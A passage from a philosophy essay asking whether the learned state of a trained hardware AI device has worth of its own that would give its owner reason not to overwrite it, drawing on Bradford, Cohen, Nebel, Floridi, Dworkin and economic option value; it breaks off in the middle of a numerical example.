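A trained system is a stronger candidate for irreplaceable value if it is a record of something that has vanished. Suppose the instruments monitored a lake that a developer has since drained, and the laboratory has lost its logs. The lake helped to set the connection strengths, and nothing trained from now on can be shaped by it in that way. A device trained on a simulated lake might behave identically, but it would be a fake record. In this case the history is central, and the owner would be erasing the part that bears it. It remains unclear whether being a record is good in itself or only useful to people who can read it. Bradford's account cannot settle this because it takes as given which properties make a thing good.

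Suppose instead that training the device was a great achievement. Bradford lists the manifestation of great talent among her likely good-making properties, and a team would have shown great talent by getting a small analog chip to do something experts had thought impossible. Most of that talent would lie in the training method, which the team can write down and use again. The learned state would matter more if the result had depended on thousands of judgments by one trainer that nobody could reconstruct, much as a painting depends on the painter's hand.

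Most devices have no such history. If other laboratories trained similar chips years ago, the logs are saved on disk and the team followed a standard procedure, the device still has properties that no new object can acquire, but the penny has such properties too. On Bradford's account, the owner of such a device has no reason to keep its learned state for its own sake.

On this view, things outside museums can also have irreplaceable value. She accepts that if Nathan watches his sunset with a dying friend whom he will not see again, the evening has irreplaceable value, because the friend's company is central to what makes it good.

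### How much irreplaceable value weighs

Matthes quotes the writer Harold Nicolson, who said in 1944 that he would let himself be shot to save Giotto's frescoes and would save St Mark's in Venice even if that caused his sons' deaths. Nicolson held that the irreplaceable is always more important than the replaceable. Matthes finds the statement distasteful, partly because it implies that human lives are replaceable.

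Bradford rejects any such ranking. John Stuart Mill held that people who know the higher pleasures would not give one up for any quantity of a lower pleasure. Roger Crisp objected that it seems quite rational to give up one Jane Austen novel for a huge and varied amount of lower pleasure. Bradford thinks this objection applies to an account of irreplaceable value only if the account adds, as Mill did, that one kind of value always outweighs the other. In her example, a demon will destroy a sentimental painting by Thomas Kinkade unless you live on thin gruel for the rest of your life, and she holds that you should let the painting go even though it is irreplaceable.

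She separates the amount of irreplaceable value from its degree. The amount depends on how far an object has the properties that make it good, so a Monet, which she takes to be the greater work, has more than a Kinkade. The degree depends on how many objects share the property that no new object can acquire. About 650 Stradivarius violins survive, and musicians take them on planes and in taxis. If only one were left, people would have reason to protect it much more carefully, although it would be no finer a violin.

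Bradford says the degree rises roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of such objects. If the relation were exact, losing one of 650 violins would raise the degree for each of the others by about 0.15%, and losing one of the last two would double it for the one left. A higher degree strengthens the reasons to protect what remains but adds no value to the world, so the view explains why the last violin is so precious without giving anyone a reason to smash the rest.

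The count depends on which property we choose. There are 650 violins by Stradivari, fewer that he made in any one year, and only one that he made on a particular morning. Unless something limits the choice, a narrow enough description can give any object the highest degree. The natural limit is to consider only the property that makes the object good, so the morning matters only if it makes the violin better.

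Counted this way, the device that learned from the drained lake has the highest possible degree, because nothing else preserves that trace. But a high degree does not make up for a small amount, and Bradford gives no rate for trading either against welfare. The amount would depend on the lake. If it was an ordinary pond, the owner could not justify leaving somebody without a hearing aid to preserve its trace.

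## The view that existing valuable things should be kept even when better ones could replace them

On Bradford's account, an owner has reason to keep a trained system for its own sake only if something that makes it good depends on a past that no new object could share. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, a Marxist, set a much weaker condition. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he defends a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when something of greater value could replace it. His conservatism concerns valuable things of every kind and is not a party's political programme.

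Suppose a sculptor offers to melt down a city's fine statue and cast a slightly better one from the same bronze. Anyone who compares only how beautiful the two statues are should accept. Cohen objects that anyone who happily makes such a swap treats the old statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value" (quoted in Nebel 2021, *Conservatisms about the Valuable*).

Cohen bases the objection on what it means to cherish something. He argues that things with value of their own deserve to be cherished, and that we do not cherish a thing if we would have no reason to regret its destruction as such. Someone who plans to use a car only until a better one comes along, for example, does not cherish it. People who care only about value would regret a net loss of it, but not the destruction of a thing that was replaced by a better one. Cohen concludes that we are right to favour the valuable things that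 already exist.

Cohen accepts that a replacement can be so much better that we should make the swap despite the bias, but he does not say how much better it must be. In a draft that Harry (2007) quotes in *The Truth in Conservatism*, Cohen asks readers not to expect him to say how far we should follow this truth in practice when it conflicts with other truths.

The laboratory's owner would face Cohen's question if the engineers could train a new model on the same chip overnight. The new model would catch slightly more faults, but training it would overwrite everything the chip had learned.

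### Whether the preference is only a habit of mind

People may prefer what already exists without good reason. *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel 2015) describes experiments in which some people choose from a plain list of options while others are told that one option is the current arrangement. People pick an option significantly more often when they think it is the current one, even when choosing the colour of a car.

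The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised a test for irrational cases of this bias. If someone resists a change in one direction, we ask whether they would also resist a change in the opposite direction. The laboratory's owner might refuse a model that catches slightly more faults, and would certainly refuse one that catches slightly fewer. The owner then has to explain why the present number is the best one, since it would be a strange coincidence if it were.

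Switching costs are often a good explanation for refusing both to increase and to reduce a system's faults, but one night of training costs little. Nebel points out that Cohen's principle provides another explanation. Either change would destroy an existing valuable thing, so the owner can refuse both without believing that the present number of faults is ideal.

This defence works only for things that are valuable in themselves. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road without accidents, expense or confusion. Many people would think Parliament has no reason to refuse just because the British now drive on the left. Cohen's principle gives it no reason to refuse either, unless driving on the left is valuable in itself.

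The experiments are also a reason for some caution about Cohen's examples. If people tend to prefer whichever car colour an experimenter calls the current one, they would probably feel that the old statue should stay even if Cohen were wrong.

### Existing things as such

Nebel distinguishes three principles that could support keeping the statue. He calls Cohen's own principle existential conservatism. It holds that we have reason to preserve an existing thing that has final value, even when something of equal or greater value could replace it.

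Nebel agrees with Cohen that we should care about valuable things and not only about the value in them, but he doubts that this rules out replacement. Someone who owns one of Princess Diana's dresses may value it for its own sake because Diana wore it. If she loses it while acquiring another of Diana's dresses that is valuable in the same way and to the same degree, it is not obvious that she has more to regret than if both dresses had been merely useful. So Cohen still has to explain what there is to regret when a valuable thing is replaced by something just as valuable.

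Cohen could reply that the principle is basic and needs no explanation, but Nebel thinks it gives the wrong results in several cases. We have no reason to make a sandcastle or a chalk drawing last as long as possible, even if we could. A permanent sandcastle might be less valuable, because part of its charm is that the tide will take it. But if that is why we let it go, we are letting it go for the sake of its value, which is the attitude Cohen criticised.

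Pleasure is also a problem for this view. A pleasant sensation is good for its own sake, yet nobody should keep one when a slightly better one is available.

In the last case, scholars discover that what they took for the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* is a fake by the medieval philosopher Averroes, and they could somehow exchange it for the original. The fake exists and may have value of its own, so existential conservatism gives them a reason to keep it and no reason to recover Aristotle's book. Nebel thinks our loyalty should lie with the original.

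Existential conservatism applies to the laboratory device only if the device already has final value, and it provides no way to find out whether it does. The owner may freely exchange a merely useful device for a more useful one. But if the device holds the last trace of a drained lake, and being such a trace is good in itself, the owner has a reason to turn down the slightly better model.

The sandcastle problem arises again here, because the device keeps learning and its learned state will be different tomorrow. If today's state is the valuable thing, the owner has some reason to freeze it by switching off the learning, which would be an odd way to respect a device built to keep learning. It is more natural to say that the valuable thing is the device as it continues to learn. Ordinary daily changes then do it no harm, though wholesale overwriting might.

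### Whether those who maximise value can agree with Cohen

Cohen presented his view as a challenge to consequentialists who want to maximise the total value of outcomes. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that they can agree with him about many of his examples if they accept that a thing's historical significance can add to its final value. One of these examples was All Souls, Cohen's own Oxford college, which he thought justified in rejecting some reforms that would bring it into line with modern research universities. A consequentialist can also defend the college's old traditions, because their history and their effect on morale mean that replacing them might lower the total value.

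Sass notes that it may not help to stipulate that the replacement is more valuable. If people are told that a new office block would be worth slightly more than an old building and still want to keep the building, they may not believe what they were told. Their judgment that the building should stay may just be a judgment that it is more valuable.

Sass therefore looks for cases where the reason to keep a thing is stronger than the reason to create it would have been. A town must choose between its cathedral and a theme park that would bring money and give the children something to do. Sass illustrates the general pattern with numbers that can be applied here. The reason to preserve the cathedral has a weight of 98, the reason to build one like it has a weight of 90, and the theme park has a weight of 95 either way. The town should keep the cathedral if it is standing, but build the theme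 park if neither exists. If a thing's value is the average of the two weights, the cathedral is worth 94 and the theme park 95, so a town that already has the cathedral should keep it even though it is less valuable.

Consequentialists can deny that people's judgments follow this pattern. They can also say that having existed adds value to a thing, but Sass finds this odd, since having existed adds no value to a cinema or a theme park. He explains the pattern in terms of respect. Tearing down a war memorial to make room for a theme park insults the dead, but a town need not insult anyone if it builds the theme park in the first place, perhaps along with a smaller memorial.

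This explanation covers only things that connect people with a shared heritage. Sass thinks we would worry about an executive who grieved over moving from one productive office to a slightly better one. He contrasts the executive with an art lover who cries because a painter has reworked a good picture into a great one, leaving nothing of the first recognisable. Sass finds the art lover's reaction reasonable, but he does not think the painter should have left the picture alone. He takes this kind of case as evidence that we need not preserve everything with final value.

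Overwriting the device is physically like repainting the canvas, since the new model takes over the old one's material. In other ways it is more like changing offices, because the staff wanted the device to find faults and the new model will find more of them. An owner who knows nothing else about the device has no more reason for regret than the executive has. Regret would be more fitting if the device were a landmark in engineering.

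### Things that someone values

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler explains the bias by people's attitudes. On his view, which Nebel calls attitudinal conservatism, we have reason to preserve something worth valuing if we value it. Valuing a thing involves seeing ourselves as having reasons to cherish and protect it. It also involves attachment, and Scheffler holds that we can be attached only to things we are acquainted with. Nobody is acquainted with a replacement that does not exist yet, so the existing thing has an advantage.

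This principle handles the awkward cases better. We value a chalk drawing partly because it will not last, so we need not see a reason to keep it forever. We are not attached to a passing sensation as we are to a friend or a painting. People attached to Aristotle's lost book would need time to become attached to the fake, and meanwhile they have reason to want the original back.

Under attitudinal conservatism, the technician may have a reason to keep the old model that her colleagues lack, because she has looked after it for three years and they have only read its warnings. Her attachment is not enough by itself, since Scheffler also requires that the model be worth valuing. Her colleagues' reason to keep it is to avoid hurting her.

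Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, drops the requirement that a thing be valuable for there to be reason to keep it. Cohen was fond of an old pencil eraser that he did not think especially valuable, and Quigley sees no difference in kind between keeping the eraser and keeping a painting. People become attached to things by giving them time and attention, and breaking an attachment hurts them. The hurt counts morally even when there is good reason to cause it. It also fades, which explains why we want to restore what we have just lost more than what we lost long ago.

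Quigley suggests we could picture the bias as a multiplier, so that a moderate conservative treats a familiar thing as, say, 1.2 times as valuable as it is. The old model saves the laboratory's staff 2 hours a week, which a moderate conservative would count as 2.4, so they would turn down a new model that saved 2.25 hours and accept one that saved 2.5.

Attachment may also be a weakness we should train ourselves out of. Quigley responds with another of Cohen's ideas, that we should accept some things as given. Someone who is always ready to leave a spouse for a similar but slightly better one will probably be less happy than someone who stops comparing, even if the search for improvements usually succeeds. People therefore do well to keep some tendency to form attachments, but they should not give up very large improvements to preserve it.

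Quigley's argument is compatible with maximising value, because the total includes the pain of breaking attachments and the benefits of being able to form them. A welfarist could accept the argument in full, since the version Quigley favours rests on people's happiness. The argument can also favour the replacement. Quigley thinks that someone who has spent years designing a dream house would have reason to want that house built rather than a slightly better one of a different design. An engineer who has spent years designing the new model could be similarly attached to it, and the owner would have to weigh her disappointment against the technician's.

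### What is good for the thing itself

Nebel thinks attitudinal conservatism leaves out too much. He does not value opera or Slavic literature, but he has some reason to prevent their destruction. He also thinks we would have reason to save a great work of art that nobody had ever appreciated, or an untouched planet too far away for anyone to know about.

Quigley replies that concern for remote planets is not an everyday intuition, whereas Cohen was trying to explain a disposition that he thought every sane person has. Quigley adds that many people happily eat factory-farmed pigs, which have a much more secure claim to matter for their own sake than a planet or a painting does, and that almost all of these people have the disposition to some degree.

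Nebel bases his own principle on rejecting G. E. Moore's view that goodness is something like mass. On Moore's view, no good is lost when we replace a thing with an equally good one, just as no mass is lost when we replace a three-gram object with another. Nebel finds this unattractive, above all for people. He thinks people have status-value, meaning they are worth caring about for their own sakes. We have reason to promote a person's good, which is how well things go for her, because she matters. One person's good cannot make up for another's in the way that one gram makes up for another.

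Object-affecting conservatism extends this beyond people:

1. Some things are worth caring about for their own sakes.
2. We have reason to want things to go better rather than worse for them.
3. Being preserved is often better for such a thing than being destroyed.
4. So we have reason to preserve it when that is better for it, even if we could replace it with something just as worthy of care.

The principle gives no matching reason to create the replacement, because many philosophers hold that existing cannot be better for a thing than never existing. If it never exists, there is nothing for which that is worse. But something that already exists can have a longer, better existence or a shorter, worse one.

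Pleasure is no longer a problem, since we care about it for the sake of whoever feels it. Even the sandcastle fits, if anything can be good for a sandcastle. Nebel suggests that a pavement drawing might be worse off if it disappears before the artist meant it to fade, but no better off if it lasts forever.

Nebel leaves open which things have a good of their own. On one view, only sentient beings do. The laboratory device has no welfare, so on that view nothing is good or bad for it, and the principle gives its owner no reason. Nebel thinks this view is too restrictive, since water and sunlight seem good for a plant. He tentatively prefers a broader one, such as Richard Kraut's view that things are good for an artifact if they help it achieve its purpose.

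Kraut's view can still apply if the device has no welfare, since oil is good for a bicycle in his sense even though nothing matters from the bicycle's point of view. But it is far from clear that overwriting would be bad for the device in this sense. If the device is the chip, its purpose is to find faults, and overwriting is good for it because the new model finds them better. Overwriting is bad only if we treat the trained system as a separate thing that exists only as long as its learned state does. The principle does not specify whether the owner should consider the chip or the trained system.

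The laboratory's plans may also matter. If it always intended to retrain the chip after three years, overwriting it on schedule is no more premature than the fading of the drawing.

Having a good is not enough, because the thing must also be worth caring about for its own sake. Things can go well or badly for the Nazi Party, to use Nebel's example, but nobody has reason to want them to go well. The right staples are good for a stapler on Kraut's view, but hardly anyone would care about a stapler for its own sake. Nebel cites the philosopher L. W. Sumner, who was prepared to think that mountains and stars can fare better or worse on some scale of perfection but doubted that this gives us any reason to want them to fare better, since they have no point of view. A trained chip has no point of view either. Nebel is inclined to give status-value to works of art, relationships and living things,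 and anyone who wants to add a trained chip to that list has to say what it has in common with them.

### A device to which no one is attached

If the technician leaves for another job and nobody else cares which model runs on the chip, attitudinal conservatism and Quigley's argument give the owner no reason to keep the old model. Anyone who still defends keeping it has to hold that existing valuable things matter even if nobody is attached to them.

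In *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021), O'Brien argues that Cohen's examples do not support his view, because ordinary theories of value explain them equally well. O'Brien offers a purer test, which Quigley describes as a comparison between two histories of a universe in which time has no beginning or end. In one, a valuable thing has always existed and then ceases to exist at some moment. In the other, the same thing begins to exist at that moment and lasts for ever. Neither history contains more of the thing, but only the first contains its destruction. Someone who prefers the second history has some reason to agree with Cohen.

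Quigley accepts that this preference may explain some people's conservatism, but he doubts that it fully accounts for the common bias towards existing things. Cohen thought every sane person has that bias, but Quigley is not sure we should question the sanity of someone who sees no difference between the two histories. The test also starts with something valuable, so to apply it to the unattended device, we would still have to know whether the device had any value to lose.

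In *Warrants to conserve* (2021), Stanhope tries to do without a general bias towards what exists, proposing instead that certain ordinary properties of a thing, or the value that rests on them, directly warrant conserving it. Someone defending the device would have to name such a property. Skill at finding faults does not favour keeping the device, because the new model has more of it. The device's exact connection strengths are as poor a candidate as they were on Bradford's account.

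Being the last trace of a notable lake is more plausibly valuable for its own sake. If it is, Cohen's principle gives the owner a reason to keep the old model, even though doing so means missing a few faults a year and nobody at the laboratory remembers the lake. The principle gives no such reason to keep a device that learned from ordinary instruments, so its owner can start the new training right away.

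## The view that order, or the work put into a thing, gives it worth

A reason to keep existing valuable things does not help an owner who does not know whether a device is valuable. Without appealing to welfare, two accounts of value could settle whether it is. A thing may have some worth simply because it exists as an organised whole, or its worth may come from the creative work, human or natural, that went into it.

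### Floridi's information ethics

The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere*, argues that everything that exists has at least a little worth of its own. He starts by noting that we can describe the same thing in more or less detail. Mary is a particular person, a human being, an animal and a physical body, and each description leaves out more about her than the one before and fits more things. At the most general level she is an information object, a term Floridi takes from programming. It means the data about a thing's state and the rules by which the thing behaves. A chess pawn's data are its colour and position, and its rules are the moves open to it. A cork could replace the wooden piece without affecting the game.

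The laboratory device easily fits this description. Its data are its pattern of charges, and its rules are how the circuit turns inputs into outputs and adjusts the charges.

Floridi argues against Kant, who held that only free and rational beings have worth of their own:

1. Suppose Mary has been brain-dead since birth and can never act freely. On Kant's view she has no claim to respect, and a surgeon could take her organs without facing any moral question.
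2. That is unacceptable, so some of her worth must rest on something she shares with a wider class, such as being a living organism.
3. That class is still too narrow, because a corpse deserves some respect, and so did the two giant Buddha statues near Bamiyan in Afghanistan.
4. The widest class to which all these things belong is the class of information objects.
5. So being an information object is enough for some minimal worth, and everything that exists has it.

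This worth is slight, and other moral considerations can override it. Mary's freedom, if she has it, gives her far more worth. Floridi uses "entropy" to mean the destruction, pollution or depletion of information objects, not entropy as physics defines it. He holds that people ought not to cause entropy, ought to prevent and remove it, and ought to protect and enrich the infosphere, his name for the whole environment of information objects.

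He tests the view by imagining two worlds that are exactly alike except that in one, somebody has destroyed a unique database. He thinks the world that still has the database is very slightly better because it contains more, though he also thinks it would be silly to call destroying an old copy of a database a crime in itself. By the same test, the earthquake that crushes the device in the sealed room makes the world slightly worse, which a welfarist denies.

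The owner's choice is harder to judge, because clearing the device and training the chip for the new project would replace one information object with another. Floridi's principles count against the clearing but in favour of the new training, and he gives no way to weigh the two.

### Himma's objections

Himma (2004), in *There's something about Mary*, concludes that Floridi's arguments do not support his thesis and that the thesis is implausible by ordinary intuitions. He distinguishes two meanings of "intrinsic value". A thing can have it in the sense that rational people typically want it for its own sake, or in the sense that it is entitled to respect, so that someone could wrong it. Pleasure has intrinsic value only in the first sense, because nobody owes it anything.

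Floridi claims that everything can be wronged. Even if nobody can wrong the device, its owner could have a reason to hesitate, as with McCloskey's painting. Refuting Floridi would therefore leave open whether the learned state has final value.

Himma takes an information object to be a set of propositions describing a thing, which makes it abstract, like a number. The pawn on his chessboard has a location in space, so it cannot be that set. Respecting Mary may then be quite different from respecting the propositions about her. If he is right, clearing the device does not destroy the information object, because a true description of the charges it held last Tuesday is still true after they are gone.

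Floridi can answer that he means the thing itself, described at a very general level. In that case the worth belongs to the actual charges and circuit, and he has to explain why such a general description should show that they have any worth.

Himma notes that most people think we may do whatever we like to a stone, for any reason, other things being equal. He also describes a weak form of moral standing. If a thing has it, anyone who destroys the thing must at least have a morally respectable reason. If Floridi's minimal worth amounts to this, the owner needs such a reason to clear the device, but needing it for the laboratory's next project is enough.

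### Whether everything deserves respect for the same reason

Brey (2008), in *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?*, agrees with Floridi that human beings are not the only things that deserve respect, and that some lifeless things probably deserve it too. But he thinks the last step of Floridi's argument fails, partly because a thing can deserve respect without having worth of its own. We respect a flag for what it stands for, and a neighbour's hammer because it is useful to him. Rocks and monuments may deserve respect in similar ways.

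Second, even if organisms, rocks and monuments all had worth of their own, each could have it for a different reason. Floridi assumes that one common attribute must explain the worth of them all. Bread, aspirin and wool are all useful and all made of atoms, but it doesn't follow that everything made of atoms is useful.

The principles against entropy also seem to forbid harmless acts. In *On Floridi's Metaphysical Foundation of Information Ecology*, the philosopher Rafael Capurro (2008) points out that they would count against deleting viruses and spam. Floridi holds that actions, which he models as messages, can be bad even though objects cannot, so he might classify spam as a bad message. Capurro finds that distinction unclear, and adds that Floridi and his collaborator Jeff Sanders later weakened the claim that every destruction of data is evil. The principles would also seem to count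 against learning, since the device can store a new lesson only by changing charges that were part of its earlier state.

### A trained system and a bin of shredded paper

Brey also objects that information ethics values everything equally, giving a work of Shakespeare no more worth than pulp fiction and a human being no more than a vat of toxic waste. Floridi says that things have different degrees of worth, but Brey replies that any extra worth comes from outside the theory, which assigns worth to things only as information objects.

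If a clerk shreds a ten-page report into 400 strips, Floridi can say this was a small evil because it destroyed an information object. But the strips are information objects too, and each has the same minimal worth as the laboratory device, so nothing at this level of description ranks the device above the bin of strips.

The amount of information in a trained system doesn't explain its worth. If each of 32 charges can take 100 levels, specifying one pattern takes 32 × log₂ 100, or about 213 bits. A random pattern generally needs all 213, and a trained pattern cannot need more, so by this measure training adds nothing. Measuring order instead would rank a page filled with the letter A above a page of *Middlemarch*. Floridi warns against confusing his idea with the quantitative measures of information theory. His definition of depletion mentions a marked loss of "quality and value", but a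 loss of value cannot explain what makes some objects more valuable than others.

The obvious difference between the device and the strips is that the device can spot faults, which makes it more useful. To show that the device also has more worth of its own, Floridi would need to argue that a skill is worth preserving even when nobody needs it. His argument from Mary to information objects doesn't address this.

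### Respect for what things mean to people

Brey proposes that information ethics drop the claim about intrinsic worth and keep the idea of respect. Things would deserve respect because of their actual or potential value to particular people or animals, or to humanity as a whole, for example as something useful, loved or symbolic. On this view, the device clearly deserves more respect than the strips, unless the strips are all that remains of somebody's will. Brey accepts that large classes of things might then deserve no respect.

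For the owner, this proposal has nearly the same implications as welfarism, since respect for the device amounts to respect for the technician and the staff. If the technician has left and the staff no longer need the device, its only remaining value is its potential value to someone.

Brey also doubts that anything contains information independently of those who might receive it. The rings in a trunk show that a tree is fifty years old only to someone with concepts such as tree, ring and time, which a Martian might lack. If Brey is right, the device that learned from the drained lake holds a record only for beings equipped to read it, so being a record could not by itself give the device worth independent of them. Floridi answers that such information rests on differences that exist whether or not any mind can know them. Brey doubts that we can make sense of a difference nobody could know,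 and sees no reason why it would make anything valuable.

### Dworkin's account of the sacred

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1993) gives a different source of worth in *Life's Dominion*, a book about abortion and euthanasia. He wants to explain why many people think it bad to end a human life even at a stage when it has no interests of its own. He thinks they regard human life as sacred, or inviolable, much as they regard great art and parts of nature. People don't necessarily want more of what is sacred. Dworkin does not wish that Tintoretto had painted more, but he would be appalled if someone destroyed one of the existing paintings.

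Such things are sacred because of the creative investment in them. Evolution, or God for believers, created the species and the landscapes, and human beings created the art. A mature woman is the product of both kinds of creation. Nature produced her body, while her parents, her culture and her own choices shaped her character, somewhat as an artist makes a painting. Dworkin warns against taking this comparison literally, because we might then value people for their style or originality. Destroying a sacred thing wastes the investment in it, which is bad even if it harms nobody.

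Dworkin and Floridi differ about things that don't yet exist. Floridi wants people to enrich the infosphere, which gives the laboratory some reason to train new devices just so that they exist. On Dworkin's account, not making something wastes nothing, since nobody has yet invested in it. The laboratory would have no reason to train more devices for their own sake, but it might have a reason not to waste the one it already has.

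Dworkin describes convictions that he thinks most people share, but he says outright that he is not defending them. He allows that they may all be inconsistent superstitions. His account can therefore show what people who hold these convictions should think about a trained system, but it gives a sceptic no reason to share them.

### What counts as investment in a trained system

Four things went into the laboratory device: the engineers' design, the readings it learned from, the electricity and machine time, and three years of small adjustments to its charges. The design survives in the drawings and the chip, and the electricity and machine time are gone whether or not the owner keeps the device. If the laboratory kept its logs of the readings, clearing the device destroys only the adjustments, so on Dworkin's account the owner must decide whether they were creative work.

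*Intrinsic Value and Investment* (1999), a critique of Dworkin, connects human investment with deliberate ends. A person can begin to invest in a thing by making a considered plan for it, and the fullest investment usually involves carrying out the plan. By this test, an engineer who chose the device's lessons week by week and corrected its failures invested in its learned state, while one who switched it on and came back three years later invested mainly in the design. The device itself made no investment, since its transistors follow a fixed rule and choose nothing. Dworkin's mature woman, by contrast, partly creates herself through her choices.

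Training might instead resemble nature's investment. Dworkin counts evolution as creative even though it follows no plan. Training also works through many small changes, and no engineer decides what any particular charge should be. But people revere evolution partly for its scale. Eric Ashby, whom the 1999 critique quotes as an earlier source of the idea, considered evolution's creative process sacred, but not its products. He thought that unnecessarily destroying something we cannot create, and that expresses millennia of evolution, was vandalism. The laboratory's training took three years, and its engineers could begin the same process again next week.

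A language model trained on the writing of millions of people has a better claim to embody human creative work. But most of that writing survives elsewhere, and the model itself survives if anyone keeps a copy of its weights. The claim would be strongest for a hardware-bound system that had learned an unrecorded language from its only surviving speakers. Even then, the creative work would belong mostly to the speakers.

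### Cost and the sunk-cost fallacy

Spending money on a thing does not give it worth of its own. If a company spends a million dollars training a chip on corrupted readings, and the chip then reports a fault in every instrument, there is no more reason to preserve it than to preserve a good device that a student trained for ten dollars. Skilled work doesn't always give a thing worth either. A forger may spend years engraving a plate for printing banknotes, but few people would want the police to hesitate before melting it down.

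*Intrinsic Value and Investment* argues that investment cannot give a thing the kind of value Dworkin has in mind. On a view of intrinsic value like Moore's, a thing's value depends only on what the thing is like in itself, and who worked on it, and how hard, are facts about its past. The paper therefore develops another account of intrinsic value, in which investment still matters. Losing something one has invested in can mean losing part of one's own past. The engineer who taught the device by hand could suffer this loss, but her colleagues could not.

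Dworkin's account may also look like the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it, even though continuing will not recover that money. Suppose the laboratory has spent $300,000 on training a device. Finishing it will cost another $50,000, and the finished device will be worth $40,000. Someone who commits the fallacy will finish it and lose a further $10,000.

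Dworkin measures the waste of a life by what he calls frustration, which depends on how much people have put into the life and how much of that is still unfulfilled. He thinks most people find an adolescent's death worse than an infant's, though the infant loses more years. Their sense of tragedy rises with the age at death until late childhood or early adolescence, stays level until at least early middle age, and then falls, because by old age most of the investment has been fulfilled. He also describes the liberal view that continuing a pregnancy can add to the waste, if the child would live only briefly and its own hopes and its family's love would come to nothing. Someone who reasons this way about the unfinished device can regret the $300,000 and still refuse to spend the $50,000.

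Judging by frustration gives different results from judging by usefulness. Suppose one device has just finished three years of training, another has been finding faults for ten years, and each would work for two more. They are equally useful from now on, but clearing the new one wastes more because the engineers' work on it has not yet produced any results. The laboratory device has been giving warnings while it learned, so some of the work put into it has already been useful.

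A critic can still object that Dworkin gives weight to the past where it should have none. A laboratory might have two equally good devices, one that an engineer trained with great ingenuity and one that acquired the same skill when a power surge happened to set its charges correctly. If the laboratory has to clear one of them, and nobody will ever know which, Dworkin's account favours keeping the engineer's device because good work deserves to last. This isn't the sunk-cost fallacy, since keeping that device uses no extra resources and nobody expects to recover anything by it. A welfarist will reject this judgment for the same reason that she rejects any final value other than welfare. Anyone who accepts it has to ask how good the work was, and three years of routine readings fed to a chip by a standard procedure would give the owner very little reason to keep the result.

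## Keeping a system because its worth may become clear later

An owner who accepts one of these accounts of value may still not know enough about a particular device to apply it. Suppose the laboratory device holds the last trace of the drained lake, and nobody knows whether the lake was an ordinary pond or the last of some rare type. If the owner clears the chip today and a historian later shows that the lake was remarkable, nobody can bring the trace back. If the owner waits and the lake turns out to have been ordinary, the owner can still clear the chip, having lost only some time and upkeep. Economists have studied choices like this since the 1960s, mostly in connection with parks and forests, and they call the value of keeping such a choice open "option value".

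Option value depends on a separate theory of what is good, because what the owner learns by waiting can matter only by a standard the owner already accepts. A welfarist might wait to learn whether anyone would ever want to read the trace, while someone who accepts Bradford's account might wait to learn whether the lake was notable enough for its last trace to be good in itself.

### Paying to keep a choice open

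The idea goes back to Weisbrod's *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods* (1964). *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Reiling and Anderson, 1980) recounts Weisbrod's example of a privately owned park with a unique resource, like the giant trees of Sequoia National Park. The owner charges each visitor the most they would pay and still loses money, so closing the park looks efficient. But some people who aren't visiting now would pay to be able to visit later, and the owner has no way of charging them. If 10,000 such people would each pay $5 a year and the park loses $30,000 a year, closing it saves $30,000 a year but gives up an option worth $50,000 a year, even if most of those people never come. Weisbrod thought this could justify a public subsidy.

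Weisbrod held that every good has some option value, but that the value is significant only when people buy the good rarely and unpredictably and restarting its supply would be very expensive. Reiling and Anderson add that the good must have no close substitute and that people must be unable to buy it now and store it. If nobody can copy a trained device, it easily meets the conditions about supply, because no one can restore its state at any price once it is cleared. But its option value also depends on whether anybody might want it, since Reiling and Anderson point out that someone who is certain never to want a thing would pay nothing for the option.

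They also ask whether the output of a development project has option value. Similarly, if the laboratory counts people who might one day want the old learned state, it must also count people who might one day want whatever the retrained chip can do. But the laboratory can keep the old state now and still train the new model next year, while training the new model now would make the old state unrecoverable.

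Economists soon disagreed about whether option value was anything new. Millard Long called it "the unrecognized son of that old goat, consumer's surplus", which is the gap between what people would pay for a thing and what they do pay. Cotton Lindsay compared it to an insurance premium, and later work supports that comparison. *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) attributes Weisbrod's option value to risk aversion, the willingness to give up some expected gain in return for less uncertainty. Option value can be negative, because paying for an option is itself a gamble, and a buyer who turns out not to want the thing has paid for nothing. Since it comes from risk aversion, a large company that can spread its risks over many projects would have little reason of this kind to keep a device.

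### When information is on its way

In 1974 economists found a reason for waiting that applies even to people who are indifferent to risk, meaning they value a 20% chance of 40 exactly as much as a certain 8. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that such people should attach extra worth to preserving a wild area if its development can't be undone and they expect to learn more about its benefits. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, independently reached a similar result, using the example of a planned ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. Arrow and Fisher called the extra worth quasi-option value to distinguish it from Weisbrod's idea.

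*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the reasoning in its simplest form, which applies to an AI system's learned state as well as to a forest.

1. If the owner clears the device now, the learned state is gone in every possible future.
2. If the owner keeps it for now, there will be a second choice later, between keeping the state (worth A) and reusing the chip after all (worth B). Neither A nor B need be known today.
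3. An owner who learns the values of A and B before making the second choice will get the larger of them, whatever they turn out to be.
4. An owner who learns nothing can do no better than pick the option that is worth more on average.
5. The average of the larger values is never less than the larger of the two averages:

E[max(A, B)] ≥ max(E[A], E[B]),

where E stands for the average weighted by probability. So learning more before the second choice can add value to waiting and can never subtract from it.

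Cost-benefit analysts, including Fisher by his own account, usually replaced uncertain future values with their averages. Henry proved that doing this leads people to make irreversible decisions more often than they should.

Waiting is still not always the right choice, because it has drawbacks too. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on environmental cost-benefit analysis, treats the benefits of waiting as something to calculate and limits them to cases where the future is uncertain, the decision is hard to reverse and delay will bring new information.

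### The owner's choice in numbers

Suppose a historian is going through old survey papers and will know within a year whether the lake was notable. In arbitrary units, reusing the chip now is worth 10 to the laboratory, and reusing it in a year is worth 9. Keeping the device running for the year costs 2. There is a 20% chance that the lake was notable, in which case the learned state is worth 40. Otherwise the state is worth nothing.

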